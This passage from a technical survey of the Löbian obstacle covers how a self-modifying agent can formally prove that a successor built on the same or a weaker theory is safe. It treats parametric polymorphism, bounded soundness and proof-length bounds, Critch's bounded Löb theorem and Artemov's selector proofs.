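Gödel's method of self-reference allows these axioms to mention Tκ itself. The formula may contain other variables, such as an action b. Lowering κ has no effect on a formula without κ. If Tκ proves "the bridge will stand for κ years", the axiom yields "if κ is above 0, the bridge will stand for κ − 1 years". This is weaker than the soundness schema, which would yield the full κ years without requiring κ to be above 0.

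### Why Tκ proves only true sentences

The symbol κ can stand for any ordinary number without making an axiom false. The proof uses induction on the value of κ:

1. If κ is 0, the new axioms are all true, because each begins with "if κ is above 0".
2. Suppose that the axioms are true when κ is n. Then everything that Tκ proves is true when κ is n.
3. Now let κ be n + 1, and suppose that Tκ proves φ(κ). By step 2, φ(n) is true. Since κ − 1 is now n, this is exactly what the axiom for φ requires.
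4. So the axioms are true when κ is n + 1, and therefore for every value of κ.

Step 3 relies on the fact that a proof is a string of symbols, so whether Tκ proves φ(κ) does not depend on the value of κ. Each theorem of Tκ is therefore true for all values of κ. An agent cannot reproduce the argument inside Tκ, because step 2 uses a notion of truth that no formula of the theory can define.

If we replace κ with 0 throughout a Tκ-proof of a sentence that does not contain κ, each new axiom becomes "if 0 is above 0, then …", which PA proves trivially. The result is a PA-proof of the same sentence, longer by at most a constant factor. Tκ is therefore a conservative extension of PA and offers no significant speed-up for sentences without κ.

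Larger values of κ correspond to the finite ladder above PA. If we add the axiom κ = 1, Tκ proves the same sentences about numbers as PA+1. With κ = 2 it matches PA+2, and so on. In effect, Tκ is the ladder with the number of the rung left open. (This comparison and the results on proof length below are derived from the definition of Tκ and are not published findings.)

### An agent whose goal is "safe for κ steps"

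Suppose that time passes in steps, and that an agent acting at step t takes an action only if Tκ proves that it leads to no harm from step t to step t + κ. At step t, the parent considers a successor that will act at step t + 1 under the same rule. It can argue as follows:

1. The successor's code permits an action b only after the successor has found a Tκ-proof that b leads to no harm from step t + 1 to step t + 1 + κ.
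2. If κ is above 0, the axiom lowers κ by 1, so b leads to no harm from step t + 1 to step t + κ.
3. If κ is 0, the parent's goal covers only step t.
4. The parent checks directly that building the successor does no harm at step t. In both cases, there is no harm from step t to step t + κ.

The parent's conclusion has the required form, so the parent may build the successor. The successor can approve a third agent in the same way, with the same axioms.

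The table follows a line of agents that begins at step 10, and supposes for illustration that κ is 3.

| Agent acts at step | Steps covered by its own proof | Steps also covered by the first agent's proof |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 to 13 | 10 to 13 |
| 11 | 11 to 14 | 11 to 13 |
| 12 | 12 to 15 | 12 and 13 |
| 13 | 13 to 16 | 13 |
| 14 | 14 to 17 | None |

The first agent can vouch for its descendants only up to a horizon that gets closer with each generation, although every descendant has a full horizon of its own. The first agent has proved that there will be no harm from step 10 to step 10 + κ, and this theorem is true for every value of κ. Someone outside the system can therefore conclude that no step will bring harm, although no agent in the line can prove this.

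The argument works only if the goal mentions κ. If the goal were "never do harm", substituting 0 for κ would turn the parent's approval into a PA-proof that whatever Tκ proves safe is safe. Tκ and PA prove the same sentences about numbers, so the Löbian obstacle would return. A goal such as "press the button within κ steps" is allowed. The agent's proof must also hold for κ = 0, so the agent has to press at once, which prevents the procrastination paradox.

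The design is also compatible with the theorem in Łełyk and Walsh that no program can list an infinite chain based on 2-consistency, because Tκ proves only that its successor's theory is sound if κ is above 0, and it cannot prove that κ is above 0.

### How long the proofs are

All generations have the same theory and therefore the same proofs, and they have no guard condition to verify. The proof approving a successor changes only in the number t, so its length is a constant plus a few times the number of digits of t.

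Consider again the button whose device searches for a contradiction. This time it searches all Tκ-proofs of up to 2^100 symbols, and if it finds a contradiction, the harm comes one step after the press. An agent at step t can prove that pressing is acceptable by considering two cases:

- If κ is 0, its goal covers only step t, and the harm would come later.
- If κ is above 0, the axiom for the formula "0 = 1" says that Tκ does not prove 0 = 1. Tκ is therefore consistent, so the device finds nothing and there is no harm.

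The proof would probably fit on a few pages. The successor can write the same proof with t + 1 in place of t, or copy its parent's. Unlike in the consistency chain, the successor presses the button whenever its parent would have.

The result changes if the harm would come in the same step as the button press. The agent then has to rule out harm even for κ = 0. Substituting 0 for κ turns its proof into a PA-proof of Con(Tκ, 2^100), which is also in effect a proof of Con(PA, 2^100), since Tκ contains PA. By Pudlák's 1987 bound, such a proof needs at least roughly 10^26 symbols, so neither the parent nor the successor presses the button.

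The agents would do no better if the device searched only PA-proofs, whereas every generation of the consistency chain has a short proof that such a button is safe. The parametric design therefore avoids a loss between generations, but when the harm is immediate, it gives every generation only what PA offers. Designers can improve on this by starting from another true theory. If they replace PA with PA + Con(PA) in the definition of Tκ, every generation has a short proof of Con(PA, 2^100), though not of the finite consistency of PA + Con(PA).

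Some buttons require more than one layer of consistency, for example when the device searches for a contradiction in PA+1. Tκ with the assumption κ > 0 proves every theorem of PA+1, so a contradiction in PA+1 would give a Tκ-proof that κ = 0. If κ > 0, the axiom would then give κ − 1 = 0, so κ would be at most 1. Tκ therefore proves that if κ is at least 2, PA+1 is consistent. This is enough when the harm comes at least two steps after the press, because if κ is less than 2, the harm is beyond the agent's horizon.

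Repeating the argument shows that each further step of delay allows the agent to deal with one more rung of the ladder:

| When the harm would come | Strongest rung whose finite consistency has a short proof here | First rung that needs a long proof |
|---|---|---|
| In the same step | None | PA |
| One step later | PA | PA+1 |
| Two steps later | PA+1 | PA+2 |
| d steps later | PA+(d − 1) | PA+d |

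The last column follows from substituting d for κ in the agent's proof, where d is the number of steps until the harm comes. This gives a proof in PA+d that the device is harmless, with only a polynomial increase in length. If the device searches PA+d for contradictions of at most N symbols, Pudlák's lower bound implies that the proof must have at least a fixed power of N symbols. If the device searches a higher rung, the proof's length grows faster than any polynomial in N, provided Pudlák's conjecture is true.

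Agents of the same generation can also rely on one another, with a similar restriction. If one agent announces that it has proved an action safe from step t + 1 to step t + 1 + κ, another agent can lower κ by 1 without reading the proof, and then needs to check only step t for itself. Unlike an agent in the consistency chain, it does not first have to prove a finite consistency statement for its own theory.

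### Versions that lose strength, and a version with ordinals

Some parametric designs do not preserve the strength of their theory. Bak's *On the Löbian obstacle* lists a 2013 note by Fallenstein titled *Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism*. Adding a lower bound on κ is an easy way to construct a formalization with this defect, whether or not it is the one the note concerns.

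A parent that reasons in Tκ with the axiom "κ is at least 5" can approve a successor with the axiom "κ is at least 4". If the successor proves φ(κ), then Tκ proves "if κ is at least 4, then φ(κ)". The parent can replace κ with κ − 1 in this statement, and it can conclude φ(κ − 1) because its own axiom implies that κ − 1 is at least 4. It cannot approve a successor with the same bound of 5 in this way, since it would then prove its own consistency. The two theories amount to PA+5 and PA+4 in the earlier notation, so the agents again move down a finite sequence of weaker theories. The bound gives the parent short proofs about immediate harm that Tκ alone lacks, but the successors lose these advantages one by one.

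A contributor to the online forum LessWrong tried instead to make the chain of trust infinite from the agents' own point of view. In the contributor's earlier variant, the agents believe that κ is a finite number and conclude that the chain must effectively end. In the new variant, κ denotes an ordinal. An agent can ask an oracle, an outside source that always answers yes, whether this ordinal exceeds a given one, and can act on proofs that assume what the oracle has confirmed. The contributor hoped that an agent would know the chain has no last member once it had confirmed that the ordinal is at least ω.

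A commenter from MIRI objected that ordinals cannot descend forever, so the chain could be arbitrarily long but never infinite. The author replied that no ordinal descends in this design. Instead, the meaning of the questions changes, so that after m steps the oracle compares κ's ordinal with the given ordinal plus m.

The author later withdrew the ordinal version after finding a different error. The proof that an agent can approve its successor has to lower κ by 1, but an ordinal such as ω has no immediate predecessor. The variant with a finite κ and an oracle remained. In the author's view it loses no strength, but it can fall into the procrastination paradox, as Herreshoff's soundness chain does. The author did not consider this serious because agents can be restricted to goals such as "never do harm", whose failure always becomes apparent by some finite time.

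The commenter did see a use for ordinals in a more elaborate design that could express goals such as doing something eventually, with the deadline chosen later.

### Weaver: acting on a proof that a proof exists

Weaver considers an agent that can easily prove that a proof of φ exists, although the proof itself is too long to carry out. One remedy is to let the agent act on a proof that φ is provable whenever it could act on a proof of φ. Tκ has a short proof that it proves Con(Tκ, 2^100), so under this rule every generation can press the button even when the harm would be immediate.

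The parent must also be able to approve a successor that follows this rule, and in the parametric design it can. Suppose that Tκ proves "Tκ proves φ(κ)" and that κ is above 0. Whether Tκ proves φ(κ) does not depend on the value of κ, so applying the axiom once yields that Tκ proves φ(κ). Applying it again yields φ(κ − 1), so the horizon still shrinks by only one step.

The same remedy fails in the consistency chain of Fallenstein and Christiano. C0 would have to rule out that C1 proves its own inconsistency, because C1 would then prove that it proves everything, and the successor could do anything. To rule this out, C0 would have to prove that C1 + Con(C1) is consistent. But that theory has the same theorems as C0, so C0 would have to prove its own consistency. Trusting only C1's consistency is therefore not enough for the shorter route, whereas Tκ's axiom is enough because it covers every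 kind of sentence.

Weaver's own proposal goes further, because an agent might prove "φ is true or φ is provable" without being able to prove either half. He adds a predicate "assertible" to the agent's theory S. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in a particular formal system. From φ one may infer that φ is assertible, but no general axiom allows the reverse inference. The rules also omit the principle that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false, because a sentence that denies its own assertibility would then lead to a contradiction.

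The extended theory proves that all its theorems are assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible. This is compatible with Gödel's theorem because the theory cannot infer that it is consistent from the assertibility of its consistency. Weaver then lets an agent do anything on a proof that φ is assertible that it could do on a proof of φ. He shows that if S is sound, the extended theory never proves a false arithmetical sentence or proves that one is assertible. An agent with this rule could press the button with immediate harm after a short proof, however large the search, because it can substitute 2^100 into the statement that its theory is assertibly consistent.

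For successors that act on their own, Weaver adds constants κ1, κ2, κ3 and so on, with the axioms κ1 = κ2 + 1, κ2 = κ3 + 1 and so on. The ith agent acts only if it has proved that the action makes "the goal is achieved" assertible κi times over, where "assertible twice" means that it is assertible that the sentence is assertible. The parent reasons as follows:

1. The successor will act, and only on a proof that its action makes the goal assertible κ2 times over. (If a failed search counts as an acceptable outcome, the parent can assume that the successor acts in some way.)
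2. Whatever the successor proves is assertible.
3. So the goal is assertible κ2 + 1 times over. This number equals κ1, so the parent may activate the successor.

All the agents use the same formal system, and only the condition for acting changes. Weaver regards the conditions as effectively equivalent. Later agents seem to face a stricter one, since κ2 is smaller than κ1, but the agents don't know definite values for κ1 or κ2.

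This construction has a weaker justification than Tκ. Any finite number of Weaver's new axioms are true for suitable ordinary numbers, such as 3, 2, 1 and 0, but no ordinary numbers satisfy all the axioms, because the numbers would have to decrease forever. Weaver infers from the finite cases that the base theory with the constants is consistent, but he assumes that his results on assertibility carry over to it. His proof that the original theory makes no false sentence assertible evaluates every numerical term as an ordinary number, so the proof as it stands does not apply to the enlarged theory. In Tκ, each agent reuses the same κ, and the proof of truth covers every value of κ.

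### Whether an agent could believe in κ

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented Tκ as a technical demonstration that agents can approve similar successors without falling below a fixed level of mathematical strength, not as the belief system of a realistic agent. As a belief system, it is open to the objection that κ has no clear meaning for the agent. A person who believes that a bridge will stand for κ years, but can never learn anything about κ, does not seem to have an ordinary belief about the bridge.

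The commenter from MIRI gave another answer in the discussion of the ordinal variant. The agent never learns the value of κ. It accepts that its descendants may be inconsistent after κ steps, because its goal is only about those κ steps. Weaver suggests thinking of his κ1 as some unspecified very large number, which he finds fairly reasonable for an admittedly nonstandard formal system.

Because Tκ is provably true for every value of κ, κ can be read more simply as a variable, and each theorem as a general statement about all its values. The agent then does not need to believe in a mysterious number. The goal is still peculiar, because designers who want permanent safety have to give the agent a goal with a horizon and rely on an argument outside the agent's theory to conclude that the horizon does not matter.

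### An implementation in HOL

A later version replaces κ with an ordinary variable. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements this version in HOL4, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. HOL4 belongs to the HOL (Higher Order Logic) family of such programs, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as popular. Fallenstein and Kumar call the technique model polymorphism and cite Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* as its source.

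The implementation formalizes HOL inside HOL. To infer φ from a proof of φ in this inner copy, it constructs a collection of sets in which the inner axioms are true and shows that φ has the same meaning there as outside. The construction assumes that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which HOL cannot prove. Such a cardinal is an uncountable size that one cannot reach from smaller sizes by forming power sets or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. This assumption is stronger than a model of HOL needs, but set theorists know it well.

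The proof in the inner copy cannot use the same assumption, which is the Löbian obstacle again. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume t nested inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before, and leave t variable. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may install updates, including updates to its own replacement mechanism. It installs version v only with a proof of the following:

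> For every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then v, and any versions it permits, behave safely for t updates.

Fallenstein and Kumar's program proves a slightly weaker consequence of such a proof: for every t, if there are t + 1 nested inaccessibles, v is safe for t updates. The initial system is safe for t + 1 updates only if every version it permits is safe for t updates. The t + 1 cardinals therefore correspond to t + 1 updates of the initial system, as the requirement demands. Developers must still verify separately that the system is safe before any update. Later versions can use the same reasoning and keep the same general replacement mechanism.

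At the top level, someone has to accept that for every t there are t nested inaccessibles. ZFC with the stronger assumption that a Mahlo cardinal exists proves that there is a model in which this is true. A Mahlo cardinal is an inaccessible κ with κ many inaccessibles below it.

As with Tκ, later versions do not need longer proofs, because neither the logic nor the form of the requirement changes. However, the horizon now counts updates instead of time steps. When t = 0, a version has no inaccessible cardinals to use, so it gains no short proof of HOL's finite consistency for harm that would come before the next update, even if that update is a year away.

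The automation takes about 1,800 lines of ML code and about 1,000 lines of supporting proof script. Fallenstein and Kumar report no proof lengths or running times, and they left a working self-modifying system for future work. They cite a 1995 survey by John Harrison on the related practice of proving a fast decision procedure correct and then relying on its answers instead of writing out full proofs. Harrison found no evidence that this had ever made an otherwise infeasible proof technique feasible, though he conceded that the speed-up was sometimes significant. Fallenstein and Kumar add that a later library for the same practice was instrumental in formally verifying the four-colour theorem.

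## Keeping the same theory and limiting proof length, from 2016

The parametric design lets all generations share a theory, but only if their goals have a horizon. Another way to share a theory is to limit the length of the successor's proofs. Parent and successor both reason in T, but the successor acts only on T-proofs of at most L symbols, where L is its allowance. Every physical machine has some allowance, even if its designers don't choose one, because its memory is finite.

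To approve this successor, the parent doesn't need the full soundness schema. It needs only bounded soundness:

> If φ has a T-proof of at most L symbols, then φ.

Here φ is the claim that an action b leads to G or to the null outcome. Löb's theorem prevents T from proving the version without a limit, unless T already proves φ. With a limit, T proves the statement for every φ and every L. (The costs below are derived from the bounds on finite consistency and are not published findings about agents.)

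### Two proofs of bounded soundness

T can prove or refute, by exhaustive checking, that φ has a proof within the allowance. If there is such a proof, T can repeat it. With an alphabet of 50 symbols and L equal to one million, there are about 10^1,700,000 strings to check.

The truth definitions that shorten proofs of finite consistency also work here. They let T show that if φ has a proof within the allowance, φ is true under the definition. T can then derive φ from its truth under the definition by working through the structure of φ. For PA, and for PA plus one sentence, the length of the whole argument is polynomial in L and the length of φ.

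Unlike the truth definition, the finite consistency statement Con(T, L) would not always be enough when φ is a law about all future times. The first counterexample to φ may be a number so large that T cannot verify it within L symbols.

The parent also needs only one such proof, because φ can contain b as a variable. That proof covers every action and every proof that the successor might find within its length limit. If the parent instead read the successor's proofs one by one, it would have to read up to L symbols for each one.

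### The minimum cost

The parent cannot make its trust proof much shorter than this if some available action b is provably bad. Suppose T has a short proof that b leads neither to G nor to the null outcome, and let φ be the false claim that b leads to one of them.

1. Since T proves that φ is false, bounded soundness implies that φ has no T-proof of at most L symbols.
2. A contradiction in T would give a proof of φ with only a few more symbols. So T has no contradiction of at most M symbols, for some M slightly below L.
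3. The parent's trust proof, with a few lines added, is therefore a T-proof of Con(T, M), and Pudlák's lower bound applies to it.

If the successor may use proofs of up to L symbols, the parent's trust proof must have at least a fixed power of L symbols, and at least about L/(log L)² in proof systems with Rosser's C-rule. Pudlák's linear upper bound is for proofs of finite consistency, but it appears to carry over to trust proofs because his method also shows that every line of a proof is true. If it does, the parent's trust proof is roughly as long as the longest proof the successor may use.

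The argument does not need a provably bad action. It is enough that T does not prove φ. Then T plus the negation of φ is consistent, and in that theory bounded soundness implies that φ has no T-proof within the allowance. This amounts to the theory's own finite consistency up to some fixed fraction of L, so the lower bound applies again, with constants that depend on φ. The parent can justify trust with a short proof only when φ itself has a short proof, in which case it doesn't need to rely on trust.

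### Paying in theory strength or in proof length

In a descending chain, the parent's theory proves the successor's theory consistent or sound with a proof of fixed length. If the successor's rule includes an allowance L, the parent only has to write down L, which takes about log L symbols. The table ignores constants and assumes that some action is provably bad.

| Allowance L | Weaker theory for the successor: digits of L added to a fixed proof | Same theory: lower bound L/(log L)² | Same theory: linear upper bound, where it applies | Same theory: strings to check exhaustively |
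|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 20 | About 2,500 | About 10^6 | About 10^(1.7 million) |
| 10^12 | 40 | About 630 million | About 10^12 | About 10^(1.7 trillion) |
| 2^100 | 101 | About 10^26 | About 10^30 | About 10^(2 × 10^30) |

An agent must therefore either give its successor a weaker theory or write a long proof. No successor could write proofs as long as the last row allows, so the length of the parent's proof in that row is not a practical obstacle. For allowances that a machine could use, the parent's proof may be short enough to write, depending on the exponent. If trust takes L² symbols instead of L, an allowance of 10^6 requires 10^12 symbols, which would fill a hard disk, and an allowance of 10^12 requires 10^24, which is infeasible.

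The exponent also determines how many generations are possible. If the parent has a proof-length limit too, its proof that the successor can be trusted must fit within that limit. When trusting a successor with limit L takes a proof of length L², a parent with a limit of 10^12 can approve a successor with a limit of 10^6, which can approve one with 1,000, which can approve one with about 32. If the proof length is ten times L, each successor's limit is at most a tenth of its parent's. In both cases the limit runs out after finitely many rewrites, much as the theories do on the ladder above PA.

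The parent cannot avoid this by handing down its trust proof as a lemma. A successor's proof that uses the lemma is longer than L once we write out the lemma's proof, so the parent's trust proof does not cover it. If an agent could prove in at most L symbols that proofs of up to L symbols are trustworthy, the allowance could stay the same forever. The proved lower bound is below L, so it doesn't rule this out, but no known construction gives a trust proof that short.

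### Critch's theorem: one proof for all allowances

The trust proof is long because each L needs its own truth definition. A parent would prefer one short proof that treats L as a variable and works for any number. For a fixed sentence φ, Löb's theorem rules this out, since trusting φ for every L means trusting it with no limit on proof length. But the goal may change with the allowance. For example, a successor with a larger allowance might have to prevent harm for more steps.

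In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that covers this case. He measures proofs in characters and assumes a proof system that can represent computable functions, write a number k in about log k characters and introduce abbreviations. His proof expansion function E measures how much longer a proof becomes when the system reasons about it. The system must prove that if φ has a proof of at most k characters, then this fact has a proof of at most E(k) characters. The theorem is:

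> Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than E(c·log k) for every constant c. Suppose T proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a T-proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k). Then there is a number K such that T proves p(k) for every k above K.

"Grows faster" means that f eventually exceeds every constant multiple of the other function. Critch expects E(k) to be at most a constant times k in practical systems, because a well-indexed proof can be checked by comparing strings. In that case f only has to grow faster than log k, as (log k)² does. The bound on E(k) is an estimate, but it agrees with Friedman's suspicion that checking a proof takes little more space than writing it.

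The proof adds length limits to the proof of Löb's theorem. It uses a function g that grows faster than log k but slowly enough that f grows faster than E(g(k)).

1. Self-reference yields a formula ψ(k) for which T proves, for all k, that ψ(k) is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
2. Suppose that ψ(k) has such a proof. T can prove this fact in at most E(g(k)) characters. From the fact and ψ(k), T gets a proof of p(k), which has fewer than f(k) characters when k is large.
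3. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) follows. T has now proved, for all large k, "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". This is equivalent to ψ(k).
4. Step 3 gives one fixed proof of ψ(k) for all large k. Inserting a particular k adds only about log k characters, so for large k the result has at most g(k) characters.
5. ψ(k) therefore has a proof within the limit, and by step 3, p(k) follows.

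Let p(k) be "action b does no harm during the next k steps", where b provably does harm at once. If T had a single proof that, for every k, it can trust proofs of p(k) up to k characters long, then T would also prove that b is harmless, and T would be inconsistent. If E is linear, the same holds for a limit of only (log k)² characters. The theorem could hardly cover much smaller limits, because a proof of p(k) has to contain the number k, which takes about log k characters, so there are no shorter proofs to trust.

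Critch's theorem shows that no single proof in T can replace all the individual trust proofs for particular values of k. Those individual proofs still exist, and the theorem doesn't determine their length. For allowances above a suitable power of log k, Pudlák's lower bound also rules out a single proof, since substituting k into it would give trust proofs shorter than the bound allows.

Critch used the theorem to show that bounded agents can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. His program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates. For large k, two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other. Everyone Critch asked about this case, dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, at first gave a wrong answer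 or an invalid argument. The copies cooperate because FairBot's code guarantees that if a short proof of cooperation exists, FairBot cooperates, which is what the theorem assumes. A parent that wants to trust its successor has no such guarantee for bad actions.

### Artemov's case-by-case proof of consistency

Sergei Artemov has argued since *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) that PA can prove its own consistency if one treats consistency as a series of separate statements. His latest account, *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026), adds that the result removes a perceived logical barrier to AI that verifies itself. If so, an agent might be able to use shorter proofs to trust a successor with the same theory.

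Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, describes the consistency of PA as the series "0 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1" and so on. He proves the series with a selector and a verifier. The selector is a program s that outputs a PA-proof of each statement. The verifier is one PA-proof that the selector always succeeds:

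> For every n, s(n) is a PA-proof of "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1".

The selector applies the truth-definition argument to one derivation at a time. This does not conflict with Gödel's second theorem, because deriving Con(PA) in PA from the verifier's conclusion would require assuming that PA is sound. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends the construction to set theory and to all extensions of PA whose axioms a program can list.

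Artemov calls a selector proof compact if all the selector's outputs use axioms from one finite part of PA. PA proves that each such part is sound, so a compact proof would yield Con(PA). *Non-Compact Proofs* concludes that Gödel's theorem rules out only compact proofs of consistency. Artemov's own proof is not compact, because more complex derivations require induction for more complex formulas.

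### Objections to calling it a consistency proof

A trivial selector passes the same formal test. It checks whether n encodes a proof of a contradiction. If n doesn't, the selector writes the check out as a PA-proof, and if n does, it derives the required statement from the contradiction. PA proves that this selector always succeeds, and the selector would succeed even if PA were inconsistent.

Artemov excludes such selectors by requiring a genuine mathematical argument for consistency first. The formal proof then only confirms that the argument uses nothing beyond PA. He adds that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also relies on an informal judgment, because PA can prove some contrived formulas that resemble Con(PA). This is a reasonable defence, but it means the evidence for consistency comes from the informal argument.

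Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows that the formal part of a selector proof contains little. T has a selector proof of a series of statements F(n), each decided by a finite check, exactly when T proves "if Con(T), then F(n) for every n". If the series expresses the consistency of T itself, this becomes "if Con(T), then Con(T)", a tautology. Gadsby does not say whether a selector proof should count as a proof of consistency. He also notes that PA has selector proofs of well-known statements that it does not prove in the ordinary sense, including the theorem that all Goodstein sequences end. Anyone who accepts Artemov's standard for consistency should presumably accept it for Goodstein's theorem too.

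Artemov argues, also in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025), that the usual formula, Con(PA), is too strong because in nonstandard models it also covers elements that do not encode real proofs. But every universal statement in PA, including x + y = y + x, covers nonstandard elements in those models. When its variables range over the ordinary numbers, Con(PA) means exactly that no proof of a contradiction exists.

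### Whether selectors make trust cheaper

Gadsby describes a selector version of soundness, in which T proves, for all d and φ at once, that T proves "if d is a proof of φ, then φ". With this result, the parent can conclude in advance that if a successor finds a proof that action b is acceptable, then T proves b acceptable. But the parent already knew that from the successor's code. Whichever definition of consistency one prefers, the parent still needs the soundness schema to conclude that b is acceptable.

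One could change the agents' rule so that an agent may also act after proving that a specific program outputs a T-proof that the action is acceptable. This is safe if T is sound. To approve a successor with the same rule, the parent must infer "T proves φ" from "T proves that program r outputs a T-proof of φ". Gadsby's results allow this when r is fixed in advance and T proves that r always halts. But the successor chooses r later, so the parent must know that any program the successor might choose will halt.

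The agents could restrict themselves to a class of programs that always halt, such as the primitive recursive ones, in which every loop has a limit set before it starts. The parent's program would then have to run whichever program the successor chose, but a diagonal argument shows that no primitive recursive program can run all the others. In this construction, the successor must therefore use a smaller class of programs than its parent, which creates another descending chain.

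With a selector, a program can write the parent's trust proof for any particular L without searching for it. The proof is no shorter, however, because Pudlák's lower bound applies to every T-proof of finite consistency, whatever method produced it. Grobner remarks that Pudlák's 1986 theorem already contains the proof-complexity substance of Artemov's selector, in quantitative form.

A selector does not guarantee proofs of reasonable length in general, either. Gadsby shows that for any function f that PA proves to have a value for every input, some series has a selector proof even though every proof of its nth statement has a code larger than f(n). His examples are self-referential, and he leaves open whether natural ones exist.

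## Giving the successor a stronger theory without losing trust

A parent has to write a long proof to let its successor keep the same theory, while handing down a weaker theory leaves the long proofs to the successor. The parent could also add something to the weaker theory before handing it over. Its additions are limited because no consistent theory proves the consistency of a theory that contains it. Suppose that T proves Con(T′) and that T′ contains T. Then T′ also proves Con(T′), so by Gödel's second theorem T′ is inconsistent. T can verify the contradiction in T′, so T proves both Con(T′) and its negation, and T is inconsistent too.

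Pudlák considers it unimportant in itself that a theory cannot prove its own consistency, since such a proof would be useless to anyone who did not already believe the theory. But for an agent that demands proof, this fact determines which successors it can build. The parent's proof of Con(T′) uses only finitely many axioms, and the successor must lack at least one of them. In the consistency chain, C0 derives Con(C1) from its trust axiom, "if ψ(0), then Con(C1)", so C1 must lack that axiom.

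The successor can still receive a good deal that C1 lacks. (The arguments below about what agents can hand over apply published theorems to the chains. They are derivations, not published findings.)

### Handing over finished results

In the soundness chain, a parent can add any of its own theorems to its successor's axioms. Let θ be a theorem of S0. S0 can prove the soundness schema for S1 + θ as follows:

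1. Suppose that S1 + θ proves φ. Then S1 proves "if θ, then φ".
2. By the soundness schema for S1, if θ holds, then φ holds.
3. S0 has already proved θ, so φ holds.

The same argument covers any finite list of theorems, because joining them with "and" gives a single sentence. The successor can pass θ to its own successor in the same way, so no later generation has to prove it again.

The argument also works on the finite ladder. PA+1 proves that every Goodstein sequence ends, so an agent reasoning in PA+1 can give its successor PA plus this theorem instead of PA alone. This prevents the loss that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used as their illustration, provided the parent thinks of the theorem before handing over.

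A parent in the consistency chain has to be more selective. C0 can approve a successor that reasons in C1 + θ if C0 proves Con(C1 + θ). This is impossible when θ is Con(C1), because C1 + Con(C1) has the same theorems as C0. But it is possible when θ is the finite consistency statement Con(C1, N), which is a Δ0 sentence:

1. C0 proves Con(C1, N) in about log N symbols.
2. PA proves every true Δ0 sentence, and C0 can prove this general fact. C0 concludes that PA has a proof of Con(C1, N), without writing that proof out.
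3. Suppose that C1 + Con(C1, N) were inconsistent. Then C1 would prove that Con(C1, N) is false.
4. Since C1 contains PA, it would also prove Con(C1, N). C1 would be inconsistent, which contradicts Con(C1).

The whole approval consists of a fixed argument and a few copies of the number N. The new axiom shortens the successor's proofs without letting it prove anything new, since C1 could already prove Con(C1, N) with a long proof. In the button example, if the parent includes Con(C1, 2^100) among the successor's axioms, the successor has a proof of a few lines and presses the button.

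The axiom Con(C1, N) for one large N also covers every smaller number. If M is at most N, every proof of at most M symbols is also a proof of at most N symbols, so the successor can derive Con(C1, M) just by comparing M and N. The parent can choose an N far larger than any proof length that could matter, such as a tower of 2^100 twos, because its proof can use N's short definition instead of its digits. The axiom is also useful to later generations. Any contradiction in C2 yields a slightly longer one in C1, so Con(C1, N) rules out contradictions in C2 up to almost the same length. Each agent can pass the axiom on by repeating steps 2 to 4 for the next theory.

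The new axiom covers only proofs in C1, not proofs in the enlarged theory T1 = C1 + Con(C1, N). C0 proves Con(T1), so it has a short proof of Con(T1, M) for every M. In T1, the shortest proof of Con(T1, M) is at least a fixed power of M symbols long once M is large compared with the length of the new axiom. If the device attached to the button searched T1-proofs instead of C1-proofs, the successor would again be unable to press it.

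A self-referential axiom would not solve this. If the parent added the statement "C1 together with this statement has no contradiction of at most M symbols", the enlarged theory would have a very short proof of its own finite consistency. For large M, Friedman's lower-bound argument would yield a contradiction of at most M symbols from that proof, so the added statement would be false.

A parent can also hand over some Π1 sentences. For example, a parent that reasons in PA + Con(PA) and would otherwise give its successor PA can instead give it PA + Con*(PA), where Con*(PA) is the slow consistency statement that Freund and Pakhomov studied. The parent can prove that this theory is consistent. If the theory had a contradiction of x symbols, PA would prove that the contradiction exists. But PA also proves that F(x) has a value, and that if it does, the theory has no contradiction of at most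 x symbols. PA would therefore be inconsistent, contrary to the parent's axiom Con(PA). The parent can carry out this argument for all x at once, because PA proves that, for each x, PA proves that F(x) has a value. The successor then has enormously shorter proofs of some of PA's theorems.

### Handing over results that nobody has proved yet

The parent has to choose the results on its list before it builds the successor. To cover later discoveries, it could tell the successor to accept any Δ0 sentence that has a C0-proof. All these sentences are true, but the parent cannot use C0 to approve such a successor. If C0 were inconsistent, it would prove 0 = 1, which is a Δ0 sentence, and the successor would accept it. Approving the successor would therefore require C0 to prove its own consistency.

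A length limit removes this problem. Let Sound(C0, L) be the statement that every Δ0 sentence with a C0-proof of at most L symbols is true. A finite check decides this statement, so once C0 has proved it, C0 can hand it over in the same way as Con(C1, N). Truth definitions give C0 a proof whose length is polynomial in L, as they do when parent and successor share a theory. If the successor later finds a C0-proof of a Δ0 sentence within the limit, it verifies the proof, applies Sound(C0, L) and concludes that the sentence is true. The written verification is at most a constant times as long as the C0-proof, if Critch's expectation about proof checking is right.

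Only the first agent has to write the long proof of Sound(C0, L). Its successor has the statement as an axiom and can pass it on with a short argument. The designers can spare even the first agent this work by giving it Sound(C0, 2^100) as an additional axiom, since they have to believe C0 before they build an agent that acts on it. Every later generation can then use any C0-proof of a Δ0 sentence, provided a machine could write the proof. For goals with a fixed deadline, no agent in the line needs a proof much longer than C0's. The first agent still has an advantage over its successor, because it has short proofs that the successor's enlarged theory has no contradiction up to a given length.

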